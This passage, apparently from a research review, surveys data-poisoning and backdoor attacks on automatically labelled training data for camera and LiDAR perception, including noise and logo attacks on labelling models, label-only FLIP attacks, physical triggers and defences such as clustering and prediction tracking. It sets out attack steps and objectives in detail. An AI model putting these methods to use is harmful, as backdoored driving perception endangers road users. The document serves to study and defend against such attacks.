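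A pasted logo might cause an error just by covering something important. To exclude this, Qraitem and colleagues counted a success only if the model gave the wrong class with the logo in place and the right class when a blank patch covered the same area. They tested on separate images. At best, single items succeeded in 90% of cases, and some combinations of text and graphics succeeded in nearly all. Items found with one model were up to 90% effective on another, with the largest drop for SigLIP, which has a different training objective.

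The wrong answers also came with higher confidence, which an attacker needs to get them past the threshold. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes noise that shifts a model's confidence without changing its answer. Across four models, the answer stayed the same in 11,959 of 12,000 cases. An attacker could perhaps use this noise to push a labeller's accidental mistakes over the threshold, or to keep correct labels below it.

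Printed words should survive being photographed better than faint noise does, but Qraitem and colleagues pasted the words into image files, at a tenth of the image size. They tested recognition of age, gender, smiles, aircraft models and countries. They did not test drawing boxes around objects in traffic.

### Can one labeller check another?

If noise fools SAM but not a vision-language model, a developer could use the vision-language model to check SAM. In *Malicious Image Analysis via Vision-Language Segmentation Fusion*, Hang, He and colleagues (2025) tested a system of this kind, though for content moderation. SAM divides a picture into regions, and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL then scores how harmful each region is.

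Noise of at most 8 levels per pixel, computed for 100 images to disrupt SAM's encoder, lowered the system's success rate at segmenting harmful objects by 48.97%. Precision, the share of flagged items that were harmful, fell by only 9.03%, and recall rose by 3.07%. Noise computed for Qwen's encoder did not harm the system, and precision rose slightly.

This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the two models have different weaknesses. Qwen received only masked and resized pieces of the altered picture, and Hang and colleagues credit the masking and resizing with destroying the noise. They also attacked only one model at a time. An attacker who knew about the check would look for noise that fools both models and survives the resizing, and Hang and colleagues concede that an arms race is possible.

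The check also repairs only part of the damage. Qwen could still recognise harmful content in a badly cut region, but a student detector needs the right box as well as the right name. If SAM misses an object, a checker given only SAM's regions can't restore it. Deleting a disputed label but keeping the frame turns the object into background, which may be what the attacker wanted. Dropping the frame or sending it to a person would be safer.

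The checker may be easier to deceive on some images than on others. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) reports noise that made Qwen2.5-VL assign a high probability to a chosen false caption when a program fed it that caption word by word. The model could still describe the picture correctly when it wrote its own description. The noise disturbed the visual features of all 200 test images to a similar degree, but the language part of the model amplified the disturbance for some images and suppressed it for others. Simple pixel statistics barely helped predict which images were vulnerable.

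Misleading words and logos are harder for a second model to catch because they transfer well between models. Two vision-language models trained on similar web data might give the same wrong label. Checking the label with a different sensor seems more promising, because a misleading word painted on a van doesn't change the van's shape in a LiDAR scan.

### Errors that survive self-training

Developers often repeat the labelling step, using each trained student to label the data for the next. In *Label-Efficient 3D Object Detection For Road-Side Units*, Dao, Caesar and colleagues (2024) found that this removes many mistakes in data from LiDAR sensors mounted at junctions, but their experiments did not include an attacker.

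The starting labels came from rules that group nearby laser points and fit a box around each group. A detector trained on these boxes scored higher than the rules themselves, with 75.84 out of 100 against 37.19 on simulated data and 21.89 against 4.3 on data from a real junction in Germany. The detector's most confident outputs then became the labels for the next round, and each further round added only about one point.

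The detector still mistook walls for cars and bus stops for trucks, which look similar as clouds of points. Dao and colleagues explain that the confidence filter can't keep all such detections out of the next round, because some have fairly high confidence. They show examples but don't count how many persisted. They did measure a different error, in the direction a vehicle faced. On the German data, its average rose from 1 degree to 60 degrees in the first round and stayed there.

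Human labels corrected much of this. With fine-tuning on 100 hand-labelled scans between rounds of self-training, the detection scores reached 99% and 96% of those achieved with human labels throughout.

*DINOSTAR* (Shahbaz, Agarwal and Sikka, 2025) trained students on labels from several rule-based teachers, on the theory that a student can average out individual teachers' mistakes. Adding scans from a second site, labelled by a second teacher, raised the pedestrian detection score from 40.8 to 61.4. Retraining on the student's own labels helped at first, but accuracy improved little after the third round. The paper did not track whether particular false detections disappeared.

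Neither experiment shows what a deliberate error would do, but the bus stops suggest a risk. Self-training removed many scattered mistakes but kept some that consistently resembled a real object, and an attacker can create such a resemblance on purpose. This may require no computation if the labelling rules are simple. The teachers in *DINOSTAR* distinguish vehicles from pedestrians by whether a box is longer than it is high, so a tall, narrow board on wheels could well be labelled a pedestrian.

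### When a sensor supplies the labels

There seems to be no published attack on LiDAR or GPS as a source of labels. Existing attacks target systems in use, and show only that the signals can be manipulated.

*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that replaying recorded false laser signals was not enough to create a fake obstacle in Apollo, Baidu's driving software, because the resulting points also had to form a shape that the detector would accept. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports an attack that succeeded about 80% of the time on average, without knowledge of the models' internals. A defence that checked whether detected objects blocked the laser's view, as real objects do, reduced this to 5.5%.

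Newer equipment is more capable. One current method can inject up to 4,200 points in any shape, according to *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark with more than 460,000 simulated scans of such attacks. Other methods remove the points of a real object so that the sensor doesn't record it. If LiDAR data were used to label camera images, injected points might put a "car" box on a picture of empty road, and removed points might delete the box from a real car. The images themselves would be unaltered, so checking them for tampering would not reveal the attack.

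The survey *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes false GPS signals that drew a yacht off course in 2013 and others that fooled commercial receivers. Suppose such a signal shifts a car's recorded position by 30 metres, and a program uses that position and a map to label frames as "approaching a junction". At 15 metres a second, the labels would start and stop two seconds too early or too late. At 10 frames a second, that makes 20 wrong labels at each end of every approach. A confidence threshold would not filter them out, because a map lookup produces no confidence score.

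### What would the student learn?

Long and colleagues, Qraitem and colleagues and the two SAM 3 papers measured errors in the attacked models. Qin and colleagues also measured errors in models that share an encoder, and Hang and colleagues also measured them in a pipeline of two models. None of these studies trained a student model on the wrong labels.

The closest complete test with pseudo-labels is Carlini's attack on a pre-trained starting model, but it used the same network as teacher and student. Research on test-time adaptation, including *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, also measures damage after learning. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) assumed an attacker who can't choose where the altered images appear in the input, and found that a small share of them significantly reduced performance. These tests had no separate teacher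 either, so they don't show how well an error passes from one network to another.

Fooling the labelling model may not always harm the model trained on its labels in the way an attacker hopes, as a result from Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) suggests. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, they trained classifiers on adversarial examples. The classifiers failed on natural images when the examples kept their original, correct labels, but the examples were useful for training when they carried the wrong labels that the noise was designed to produce. They conclude that the noise contains real features of the wrong class, which a network can learn from even though a person can't see them.

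A deceived teacher would supply those wrong labels, so its student might learn something true about speed limit signs from noise on a stop sign. A teacher that resisted the noise would supply the correct labels, and noisy images with correct labels are what ruined training in Fowl and colleagues' experiments. But Fowl and colleagues were trying to make whole data sets useless to others, whereas the attacker in the inferred chain controls a small share of the data. Their result also doesn't cover missing labels. To find out what happens in practice, someone would have to alter a small share of frames, label the whole set with a fixed teacher, train a student on it and test that student on unaltered scenes.

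## How is a hidden trigger planted?

A backdoor is meant to make a model give the attacker's answer for any image that contains the trigger, whereas Carlini's attack affected only one chosen image. An ordinary accuracy test does not reveal either attack. Automatic labelling makes some of these attacks harder and has almost no effect on others, depending on whether the attacker can change the images, the labels or both.

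### The original attack changes image and label

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the backdoor in *BadNets* (2017). One of their classifiers read traffic signs correctly, but took a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the sign had a yellow square on it. To plant such a rule, the attacker:

1. chooses a trigger and a target class, the answer that the trigger should produce
2. adds the trigger to a few training images of other classes
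3. changes the labels of those images to the target class
4. puts the images back into the training set.

The poisoned images have little in common except the trigger, so the model learns to predict the target class from it. Researchers then add the trigger to test images from the other classes. The attack success rate is the share of these images that the model assigns to the target class.

Automatic labelling makes step 3 harder. A good labeller would still classify a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a stop sign, and training on that label teaches the model to ignore the square. The attacker would also have to alter the label file or cause the labeller to mislabel the image.

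An attack called DeHiB (2021) adds noise to the triggered images so that the model in training will mislabel them as the target class. When Shejwalkar and colleagues poisoned 0.2% of CIFAR-10 this way, the success rate was only about 1% against each of the five training methods, and no higher than 36% even when the attacker also knew the labelled images. They explain that the distortions applied during training destroy the noise, so the images don't get the label the attacker wants.

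Wrong labels can also expose the attack if a person inspects the images. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank 50,000 others, 100 of them poisoned, by how well their labels fitted. The 300 worst-fitting images included about 20 of the poisoned ones, which were visibly mislabelled.

### Images that match their labels

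An attacker can keep the labels correct by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. If that class is "bird", every poisoned image shows a bird and is labelled "bird". Turner and colleagues found that this hardly works when the trigger is a small pattern in one corner. Even at 25% poisoning, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. The model can recognise the bird by its shape, so training does little to make it rely on the pattern.

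The label-consistent attack therefore makes the bird harder to recognise before adding the trigger. One version adds adversarial noise computed on a separate model. The other uses a generative model to move the picture partway towards another class. The changes are small enough that a person still sees a bird, and the label stays the same. Training adjusts a model most strongly on the images it gets wrong, so these pictures influence it heavily, and the trigger is the easiest way to classify them correctly.

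Turner and colleagues also redesigned the trigger, which was originally a black-and-white pattern of three by three pixels. Their fainter version shifts the existing pixel values by, for example, 16 or 32 levels out of 255 instead of replacing them. An attacker can train with the faint pattern and use the full-strength one at inference. The researchers also copied the pattern into all four corners so that it stays visible when the training program flips or crops the image.

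All this assumed that labels were fixed before training, with no automatic labeller. Connor and Emanuele later tested the attack under the same assumption, poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10. On average, the attack succeeded 32.9% of the time without noise and 82.6% of the time with noise of up to 8 levels per pixel.

Some clean-label attacks use no trigger at all. *Poison Frogs* (2018), by Shafahi and colleagues, targets one particular image t. The attacker starts from an ordinary image b of the class that the model should wrongly assign to t, and looks for a poisoned image x that minimises

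‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β · ‖x − b‖²

where f gives the features that a network extracts from an image. The first term makes x resemble the target as the network represents it. The second keeps x looking like b to a person, and β sets the balance between them. A model trained on x with the correct label for b may then assign that label to t as well.

Matching features works best when the victim keeps the same feature extractor. *MetaPoison* (2020), by Huang and colleagues, instead simulates a few training steps and adjusts the poisoned images based on how those steps would change the model's prediction for the target. Both attacks control the prediction only for the target image, so each additional image would need new poison. Both also assume the labels are fixed. If a model assigned them, it might give x the target's label, because x was built to have the target's features.

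### When the model guesses the labels

In semi-supervised learning, an attacker who controls only unlabelled images can benefit from correct guesses. Suppose the trigger should mean "horse". The attack by Shejwalkar and colleagues then works as follows:

1. The attacker adds the same faint grid to 100 pictures of horses and puts them among the unlabelled images.
2. The model learns to recognise horses from the few clean, labelled images. The grid is faint, so the model soon recognises the poisoned horses too.
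3. Once its confidence passes the threshold, the program gives them the pseudo-label "horse", which is correct.
4. The horses differ in pose, colour and background, but the grid is always the same. It is the easier cue, and the model learns to associate it with "horse".
5. At inference, the attacker adds the grid to a picture of a truck, and the model classifies it as a horse.

Measurements during training support this account. With FixMatch, the share of poisoned images labelled "horse" rose first, and the attack success rate rose later.

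Shejwalkar and colleagues chose the grid after testing why older attacks failed. Because DeHiB had failed, they decided to take the poisoned images from the target class. They then tried a trigger of four bright squares on correctly labelled images, which succeeded at most 15% of the time on CIFAR-10. FixMatch and similar methods blank out or crop part of each picture, which can remove a small trigger. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that a trigger should cover the whole image and repeat, so that any remaining piece still works.

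The source of the labels can greatly affect whether an attack works. *Narcissus*, a clean-label attack designed for fixed labels, uses a trigger made of noise optimised to look like the target class to a model. It succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 with fixed labels, even when training included strong distortions, but at most 1% of the time with guessed labels. Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect that the noise prevents the poisoned images from getting the target label. Automatic labelling stopped this strong attack, but a later attack with a simpler trigger succeeded.

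With the grid, the attacker needed to poison only 0.2% of the training data, which was 100 images in CIFAR-10, 150 in SVHN and 200 in STL-10. The attack's success rate was 82% to 97% on CIFAR-10 (with only 50 poisoned images for one method, UDA) and 92% to 97% on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes. The success rate exceeded 80% in 14 of the 18 combinations of data set and training method. In the other four it was between 50% and 57%, although one passage in the paper puts every case above 80%. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most about 1.5 percentage points. Each CIFAR-100 figure comes from a single run.

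Poisoning more images did not always strengthen the attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues tried rates from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the attack was relatively weak at both ends of the range. The model didn't learn the trigger from too few poisoned images, but when there were too many, some of them received arbitrary labels, so the same grid appeared with several classes and became a less useful cue.

### Two trigger designs compared

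Connor and Emanuele studied the same problem at about the same time, but focused on how difficult the poisoned images should be to classify. They used the four-corner trigger from Turner and colleagues and varied the noise beneath it. The table compares the two groups' main experiments on CIFAR-10 with FixMatch. In both, the model being trained predicted the labels of the poisoned images.

| | Shejwalkar and colleagues | Connor and Emanuele |
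| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | faint grid over the whole image | visible patch in each corner |
| Poisoned images | 100 (0.2%) | 500 (1%) |
| Clean labelled images | 100 | 250 |
| Training steps | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Success without added noise | 88.1% | 73.7% |
| Success with moderate noise | not tested | 93.6% |

The grid looks more efficient, since it needed a fifth as many images and was harder to see. But the two groups used different target classes and amounts of training, so the difference may not come from the trigger alone. Connor and Emanuele's results suggest that a trigger needn't cover the whole image, as long as enough copies survive the cropping. Their attack also had high success at a poisoning rate of 1%, so the decline in success that Shejwalkar and colleagues saw as the rate approached 0.5% may be specific to the attack Shejwalkar's group used.

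More noise kept improving the attack when labels were fixed, but with guessed labels only moderate noise helped. Strong noise made the attack fail because the model assigned the poisoned images to many different classes. Blending each image with one from another class gave the same pattern. The attack worked for some classes when the other image made up 20% of the blend and for all the tested classes at 40%, but failed at 60%.

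Sometimes only a very small amount of confusion helps the attack. In one test with 500 poisoned images, replacing 25 of them with heavily altered ones made the attack slightly stronger, but replacing a quarter of them made it fail. An attacker who can't test the poison on the victim's model could easily misjudge the amount.

Connor and Emanuele also saw the attack's success rate stay low for many training steps and then rise steeply. At that point the model confidently assigned nearly all the poisoned images to the target class, including some it had earlier assigned to other classes. The trigger had begun to influence the pseudo-labels, which then strengthened the trigger further.

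Connor and Emanuele's unaltered images worked much better with guessed labels than with fixed ones (73.7% against 32.9%), which they call surprising. One possible reason is that a model with only 250 labels has learned the natural features of each class less well, so a simple pattern helps it more. However, the results vary by class, and the averages come from only five runs.

These experiments don't include a separate teacher, but Shejwalkar and colleagues approximated one by testing their grid with fixed, correct labels. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 88.9% when training included strong distortions. If a teacher such as SAM 3 recognises the horse despite the faint grid, its student also receives correctly labelled images containing the grid. An accurate teacher would then offer no protection, because this attack depends on correct labels. This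 is an inference, since both groups tested classifiers of small images, not object detectors.

### Changing only the labels

An attacker who controls only the labels can't put the trigger in any training image. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that such an attacker can still plant a backdoor. Their attack, FLIP, relabels clean images that influence training in a similar way to images with the trigger.

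The attacker first trains an expert, a model with an ordinary backdoor, on images of trucks that carry the trigger and the wrong label "deer". The attacker saves the model's parameters at many points during training. The attacker never releases the expert and uses it only to learn how a model's parameters should change for the backdoor to form.

Next, the attacker looks for labels that produce the same movement with clean images. Let θ be the expert's parameters at one saved point. One training step on the poisoned batch moves them to θ′. A step from the same point, on a batch with clean images and adjustable labels, moves them to φ′. The attacker adjusts the labels to minimise

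L = ‖θ′ − φ′‖² / ‖θ′ − θ‖²

L is 0 if the two steps end at the same place, and 1 if the second step doesn't move the parameters. The labels at this stage are soft, meaning each one spreads its probability over several classes.

Finally, the attacker turns the soft labels into a small number of ordinary wrong ones. The attacker scores each image by subtracting the value for the correct class from the highest value for any wrong class. If a truck's label has a value of 2.1 for "deer" and 0.4 for "truck", the score is 1.7. The attacker changes only the labels with the highest scores.

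The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for a small network trained on CIFAR-10. The wave is a faint pattern of stripes over the whole image, the corner patches are the trigger from Turner and colleagues, and the last trigger changes three pixels.

| Changed labels | Wave | Corner patches | Three pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 (0.3%) | 12.4 | 28.4 | 3.3 |
| 300 (0.6%) | 54.9 | 95.3 | 6.0 |
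| 500 (1%) | 87.2 | 99.6 | 10.8 |
| 1,000 (2%) | 99.4 | 99.5 | 21.2 |
| 1,500 (3%) | 99.8 | 99.9 | 29.9 |

With the wave, 1,000 changed labels lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.4% to 90.7%. The results depend on the network as well as the trigger. The same number of changes gave a success rate of 81.2% with ResNet-18 and 48.0% with VGG. These are averages over ten runs, so they are steadier than many results in this field.

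Planting the backdoor by labelling random trucks as deer took about ten times as many label changes as using the images FLIP selected. Choosing the images whose pixels most resembled the trigger did no better than choosing at random. FLIP therefore finds a relation between images and trigger that a person would probably not notice by looking at them.

The headline figures come from conditions that favour the attacker, who knows the training images and the network and attacks only images of trucks at inference. Jha and colleagues relaxed these conditions one at a time and found that the attack was weaker when the trigger had to work on every class, or when the attacker knew only some of the training images. Changing the network mattered less in one test, where 1,500 label changes computed for a ResNet-32 still gave 98% success on a ResNet-18. When the victim instead retrained the last layer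 of a large vision transformer, the success rate was 40%.

FLIP corrupted some of a data set's correct labels and did not involve an automatic labeller, but an intruder with write access to a labeller's output could do the same. Changing 300 labels in a set of 50,000 would be hard to notice if the labeller already made several hundred mistakes. A confidence threshold would not catch the changes if the intruder could also edit the scores stored with the labels.

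Jha and colleagues tested only classifiers that give one label per image. An earlier attack, *Clean-Image Backdoor* (2023), handles images with several labels, which are closer to street scenes. Jha and colleagues say that its trigger is a particular combination of objects in the picture, and that it can make a model miss an object or report one that isn't there. An attacker would then need no artificial pattern at inference, only a scene containing those objects.

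### Does a corrupted teacher pass on its backdoor?

A developer may download a teacher model that already contains a backdoor. If the student trains only on clean images, the trigger never appears, and the teacher never outputs the label the attacker wants. Jha and colleagues tested this with a teacher whose backdoor worked 99.9% of the time. In the student, it worked only 0.2% of the time.

A variant called softFLIP gets around this obstacle by corrupting the labels of the clean images. A teacher often outputs a probability for every class, known as a soft label, and the student learns from all of these probabilities. The attacker can then use soft labels directly instead of rounding them to a single class. A weight sets how much of the corrupted label is mixed into the correct one, and so how visible the manipulation is. If the correct label is 100% "truck", the corrupted one is 60% "deer"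 and 40% "truck", and the two have equal weight, the student receives 30% "deer" and 70% "truck", so the correct class still has the highest probability.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 student, softFLIP gave a better combination of attack success and clean accuracy than FLIP. However, softFLIP computes labels for particular images, so it suits a hijacked labelling service better than a model that the developer downloads and runs. With a downloaded model, the attacker would also have to make the teacher output those labels for the developer's images.

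Keeping the images clean is therefore an important condition. If an attacker supplied the backdoored teacher and could also put the trigger on a few unlabelled pictures of trucks, the teacher would label those trucks "deer". The student would then receive the same mislabelled data as in *BadNets*, although nobody had edited a label file. This follows from how the original attack works, but Jha and colleagues did not test it.

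### Real objects as triggers

An attacker can't add a digital pattern to a car's camera images without access to the system. A real object could serve as the trigger instead, but it looks different in every photograph, so a model that has memorised one exact pattern may not respond to it.

In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (AAAI 2026), Dao, Doan and Wong planted backdoors triggered by sunglasses, a fake beard, a tennis ball or a phone. The trigger object appears only at inference. In one test, the attack aimed to make the model classify a cat with a tennis ball as a koala. The poisoned training images were correctly labelled pictures of koalas without a ball, altered only by noise of up to 16 levels per pixel.

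Their most successful method, gradient matching, resembles FLIP but changes images instead of labels. The attacker computes how a model's parameters would move if it trained on real photographs of cats with tennis balls, wrongly labelled "koala". The attacker then adds noise to the koala images so that training on them moves the parameters in the same direction. The noise is chosen to minimise 1 − cos(a, b), where a and b are the gradients from the two sets of images. This value is 0 when both gradients point the same way.

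The attacker altered 26 to 30 images for each trigger, or under 0.3% of the training set. The table shows success rates (%) when the victim retrained an entire pre-trained network on the poisoned data. The two comparison attacks put the trigger in the training images and changed the labels.

| Trigger | Noise, correct labels | Real photographs, wrong labels | Digital copy of the object, wrong labels |
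| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunglasses | 99.1 | 99.5 | 17.3 |
| Fake beard | 100.0 | 100.0 | 59.5 |
| Tennis ball | 75.3 | 73.0 | 26.6 |
| Phone | 61.5 | 56.4 | 1.2 |

The digital copies did badly, as expected if the model had learned a fixed pattern. The noise attack did about as well as wrongly labelled photographs. Its lead for the tennis ball is within the variation between the three runs, which weakens the claim that it outperforms them. The success rates may also be somewhat too high, because the test used all the photographs with the trigger, including the half that the attacker had used to compute the noise.

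Dao, Doan and Wong also tried a simpler attack, adding correctly labelled images of the target class with the trigger visible. This approach worked for Shejwalkar and colleagues with a grid, but here the success rate did not exceed 0.1% in any test. Putting an object beside a few stop signs and waiting for a car to photograph them may therefore achieve nothing, at least with an ordinary object and about 30 pictures.

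For the noise attack, the attacker needs access to the image files, photographs of the source class with the object, and knowledge of the victim's network. When the attacker prepared the noise on one type of network and the victim used another, the success rate was between 0% and 2.4%. Noise prepared on four types together had a success rate of 87% to 94% on three of them and 37% on the fourth. But the victim's type was always one of the four, so these results don't show that the attack works against an unknown network.

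The labels were fixed and correct throughout. An automatic labeller would probably still recognise most of the koalas, but the noise could also make it drop some of them or lose confidence. *Narcissus* failed with guessed labels, which is a reason to test whether this attack would still work with automatic labels.

Physical triggers have also been used outside face and animal recognition. Parsons and Li, whose LiDAR attack is described below, cite earlier clean-label physical backdoors against camera systems that classify traffic lights and detect lanes. In a labelling pipeline for cars, such triggers would at least be visible to the cameras that collect the training data.

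### A cluster of laser points

Parsons and Li (2026), in *MIRAGE*, planted a trigger in LiDAR data. Their main target was PointPillars, a detector that groups laser points into vertical columns before detecting objects. They wanted it to report a car where a pedestrian or cyclist carried the trigger. They say nearly all earlier backdoors against LiDAR detectors relied on altered labels.

The attacker first trains a substitute detector that recognises only cars. The trigger starts as a random cloud of 250 points in a sphere two metres across. The attacker moves the points until the substitute detects a car there with high confidence, then adds the cluster to real cars in the training data. The labels remain correct because the objects are cars. At inference, the attacker adds the same cluster to a person.

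At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the attacker altered 16 of 3,260 KITTI frames. All labels came from KITTI's own annotations, and a program inserted the trigger digitally. Parsons and Li then tested 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists with the trigger. They counted a misclassification when the detector no longer found the person and reported a car within three metres of the trigger. The misclassification rate was 63% for pedestrians and 83% for cyclists, an average of 73%.

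A random cluster of the same size and density, used in the same way during training and testing, reached 42%, so optimising the points added 31 percentage points. The random cluster hid every person and the optimised one hid 99%, so optimisation mainly affected whether a car appeared in the person's place.

Parsons and Li did not report how an unpoisoned PointPillars detector responds to the same clusters, so it is unclear how much of the effect is due to a backdoor. Each cluster contains 1,000 points after copying, enough to obscure a distant pedestrian, and the attacker has shaped it to look like a car to another detector. Some of the 73% may therefore be evasion that would work without poisoning. Testing a clean detector would settle this with fairly little effort.

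The result also comes from one training run, and it counts cars that the detector reported with a confidence as low as 0.1. The score for ordinary detection fell by 6.1 points out of 100. Parsons and Li attribute this to the extra round of training, because the model with the random cluster lost 7.7 points. That model was also trained on poisoned data, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the extra training from that of the poisoning.

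The same trigger design was less successful against SECOND, which divides space into small boxes. Even with 10% of the frames poisoned and looser criteria for success, the optimised cluster succeeded 47.5% of the time, less often than the random cluster at 56.5%. When only cars with a confidence of at least 0.5 counted, the optimised cluster did better, with 25.5% against 8%.

A roadside version would need no access to the developer's files, because the attacker could put the object on parked cars and let survey vehicles record it. Automatic labelling would probably help the attacker, since the recording would show a car with an attachment that also looks like a car. Parsons and Li propose a device made of chrome reflectors on thin dark struts, which a pedestrian could wear as a backpack, but they have not built it or tested it with a real sensor. The version they illustrate is only 0.4 metres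 across and is meant to make objects disappear. In their simulations, the rate of false cars stayed low until the trigger was about two metres wide, which would be hard to carry on one's back.

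## Can poisoned training data be found or made harmless?

Developers can detect poisoned data from several known attacks, and some filters work almost perfectly on small test datasets. But every filter relies on a trace, such as an unusual similarity among the poisoned images or a label that differs from a second model's prediction, so an attack designed to avoid leaving that trace can get past the filter.

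### Images that are too similar

The poisoned images in Carlini's basic attack are easy to find because they are all blends of the same two pictures. If each image is treated as a point whose coordinates are its pixel values, any three blends lie on a straight line. Sampling images at random and checking for such lines found the poisoned images in under ten minutes on a graphics processor. The check fails when the attack uses a generative model instead, because those images are not pixel blends.

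Agglomerative clustering is more general. The program starts with each image in its own group, then repeatedly merges the two closest groups until the smallest remaining distance exceeds a set limit. The images along an attacker's path end up in one large group, and deleting the largest group completely prevented the attack in Carlini's tests. But he measured distance by pixel values, and warns that an attacker could defeat the method by shifting the images slightly or changing their colours.

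Driving data would cause a further problem. A car recording 10 frames a second produces 600 nearly identical frames during a 60-second wait at a red light, and these could easily form a larger group than the poison. Deleting near-duplicates before the search would help and might also break up the attacker's path, but Carlini didn't test this.

### Predictions that follow one another

Carlini's other defence relies on how the attack works rather than on what the images look like. Many other images normally influence the label a clean unlabelled image gets, whereas an image on the attacker's path gets its label mainly from its neighbours on the path. The model's predictions for an image on the path should therefore change in the same way as its predictions for a few other images, but slightly later.

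The test has five steps:

1. After every epoch, the program records the probabilities that the model gives to each class for each unlabelled image.
2. It subtracts each epoch's probabilities from those of the next epoch to get the changes.
3. It compares the changes for each image with the changes for every other image one epoch later.
4. For each image, it averages the five smallest differences.
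5. It removes the images with very low averages and trains a new model on the rest.

The difference between images u and v is

d(u, v) = ‖μᵤ(0, K−2) − μᵥ(1, K−1)‖²

where K is the number of recorded epochs and μ(a, b) is the list of changes from epoch a to epoch b, followed by the prediction at epoch b. A small d means that the predictions for v copied those for u with a delay of one epoch.

Here is an invented example with two classes, "bird" and "truck", and four epochs.

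| Image | Probability of "bird" after each epoch |
| --- | --- |
| a blend on the path | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 |
| the next blend | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 |
| an unrelated image | 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |

The first blend's probability rises by 0.4 twice and ends at 0.9. The next blend follows the same pattern one epoch later, so d between them is 0. Over that later period, the unrelated image's probability changes by 0 and then 0.1, and ends at 0.4. These values differ from the first blend's by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. The probabilities of "truck" differ by the same amounts, so d = 2 × (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.25) = 1.

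The test separated poisoned from clean images perfectly in every task where the attack had succeeded. In a FixMatch run with 0.2% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the clean images had an average value of about 0.02, while every poisoned image was below 0.0002. Using anywhere from two to ten neighbours gave similar results. When the attack had failed, the test still found all the poisoned images but also flagged 0.1% of the clean ones, or about 50 images in CIFAR-10. Removing those did not measurably reduce accuracy.

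This defence doubles training time, because the developer has to train once to collect the predictions and again without the poison. Each STL-10 run took more than five days, so training twice would take more than ten. Carlini expects future attacks to defeat the defence and presents it as a baseline for later work.

The method's false-positive rate could be far higher than 0.1% on driving video. The clean images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates, whose predictions naturally move together. CIFAR-10 has a few of these, but a driving video consists largely of them. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the data set's size, so checking a million frames means comparing about a trillion ordered pairs unless the program uses a shortcut.

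With a fixed teacher, labels also don't spread during training, so the delay that the test measures may not occur. The test might find the images in a backdoor attack, because they share a trigger and could influence one another strongly, but Carlini's study did not include backdoors.

### Features that stand out

Backdoor defences often examine a network's features, the numbers it computes inside its layers. Pictures that share a trigger may produce similar features even when they look varied to a person.

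Spectral signature methods take all the images with one label, subtract the average features from each image's features, and find the direction in which the results vary most. They then score each image by the square of its position along that direction and remove the images with the highest scores. If clean stop signs lie between −1 and 1 along that direction and triggered ones lie around 6, the clean images score at most 1 and the triggered ones about 36.

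The 2026 paper *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* compares several methods of this kind. SPECTRE (2021) estimates how clean features vary, which makes the poisoned ones stand out more. It works well when the attacker controls under 1% of the data, but may miss subtle clean-label poison. Activation clustering (2018) splits the features of each class into two groups and removes the smaller one. It found simple backdoors almost perfectly on small images, but assumes that poisoned and clean features separate clearly, and an attacker can design poison whose features resemble clean ones. PatchSearch (2023) works on data without labels but finds only visible patches, so it would probably miss the faint grid that Shejwalkar and colleagues used.

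These methods can rely on opposite signs of poisoning. Agglomerative clustering removes images that are too close together, so it would miss a single isolated poisoned image. Deep k-NN, another method in the comparison, removes images that do not fit in with their nearest neighbours, so it might miss a chain of closely spaced blends.

The same paper, from June 2026, proposes a detector that needs no model trained on the suspect data. It runs every image through ImageBind, a published network with 1.2 billion parameters, and a simple classifier then uses the resulting features to sort the images into "normal" and "poisoned". The best version trained on 100 of 1,000 images and classified the other 900 without a mistake. It also did best on two collections of face photographs it had not been trained on, one of them with 140,000 images.

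The "poisoned" images in the experiment were adversarial examples computed to fool an already trained classifier. Nobody trained a model on them to see whether it would learn anything wrong, so the experiment did not involve poisoning. Fowl and colleagues showed that adversarial examples can ruin training, so the detector may still be useful, but the researchers did not test it on blended images, grids, physical triggers or wrong labels. The changes to the images were also fairly strong, at up to a tenth of the scale, or about 25 levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

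The detector was less reliable on 100 images from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The researchers plan to address this by combining several detectors. They did not test an attacker who adjusts the noise until the ImageBind features look normal, which anyone could attempt because ImageBind is publicly available.

### Labels that another model disputes

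If the poison consists of wrong labels, a second model's predictions may contradict them. One way to use a second model is the per-object co-teaching of Bhaskar and colleagues, in which two students choose training boxes for each other. Each student ranks the boxes for its partner by its own error in predicting their position and class. The students use every box at first, and the share they ignore rises steadily to 20% over the first 150 of 300 epochs.

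Choosing individual boxes scored 46.61% on the KITTI driving images, against 39.35% for discarding whole images. Human labels on every image scored 90.3%, so most of the damage from the automatic labels remained. On ACDC, a collection of driving scenes in fog, snow and other bad conditions, choosing boxes came within about two points of human labels (27.31% against 29.57%), but even the detector trained on human labels was poor.

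The method can't restore a box that the teacher missed. Because the two students train on the same data, both may easily learn a consistently repeated wrong label and discard a correct box around a rare, difficult object. A method called De-Pois avoids the shared data by comparing the main model with a companion trained to behave like a clean one, but according to the 2026 comparison, it needs some clean data and remains vulnerable to attacks designed to defeat it.

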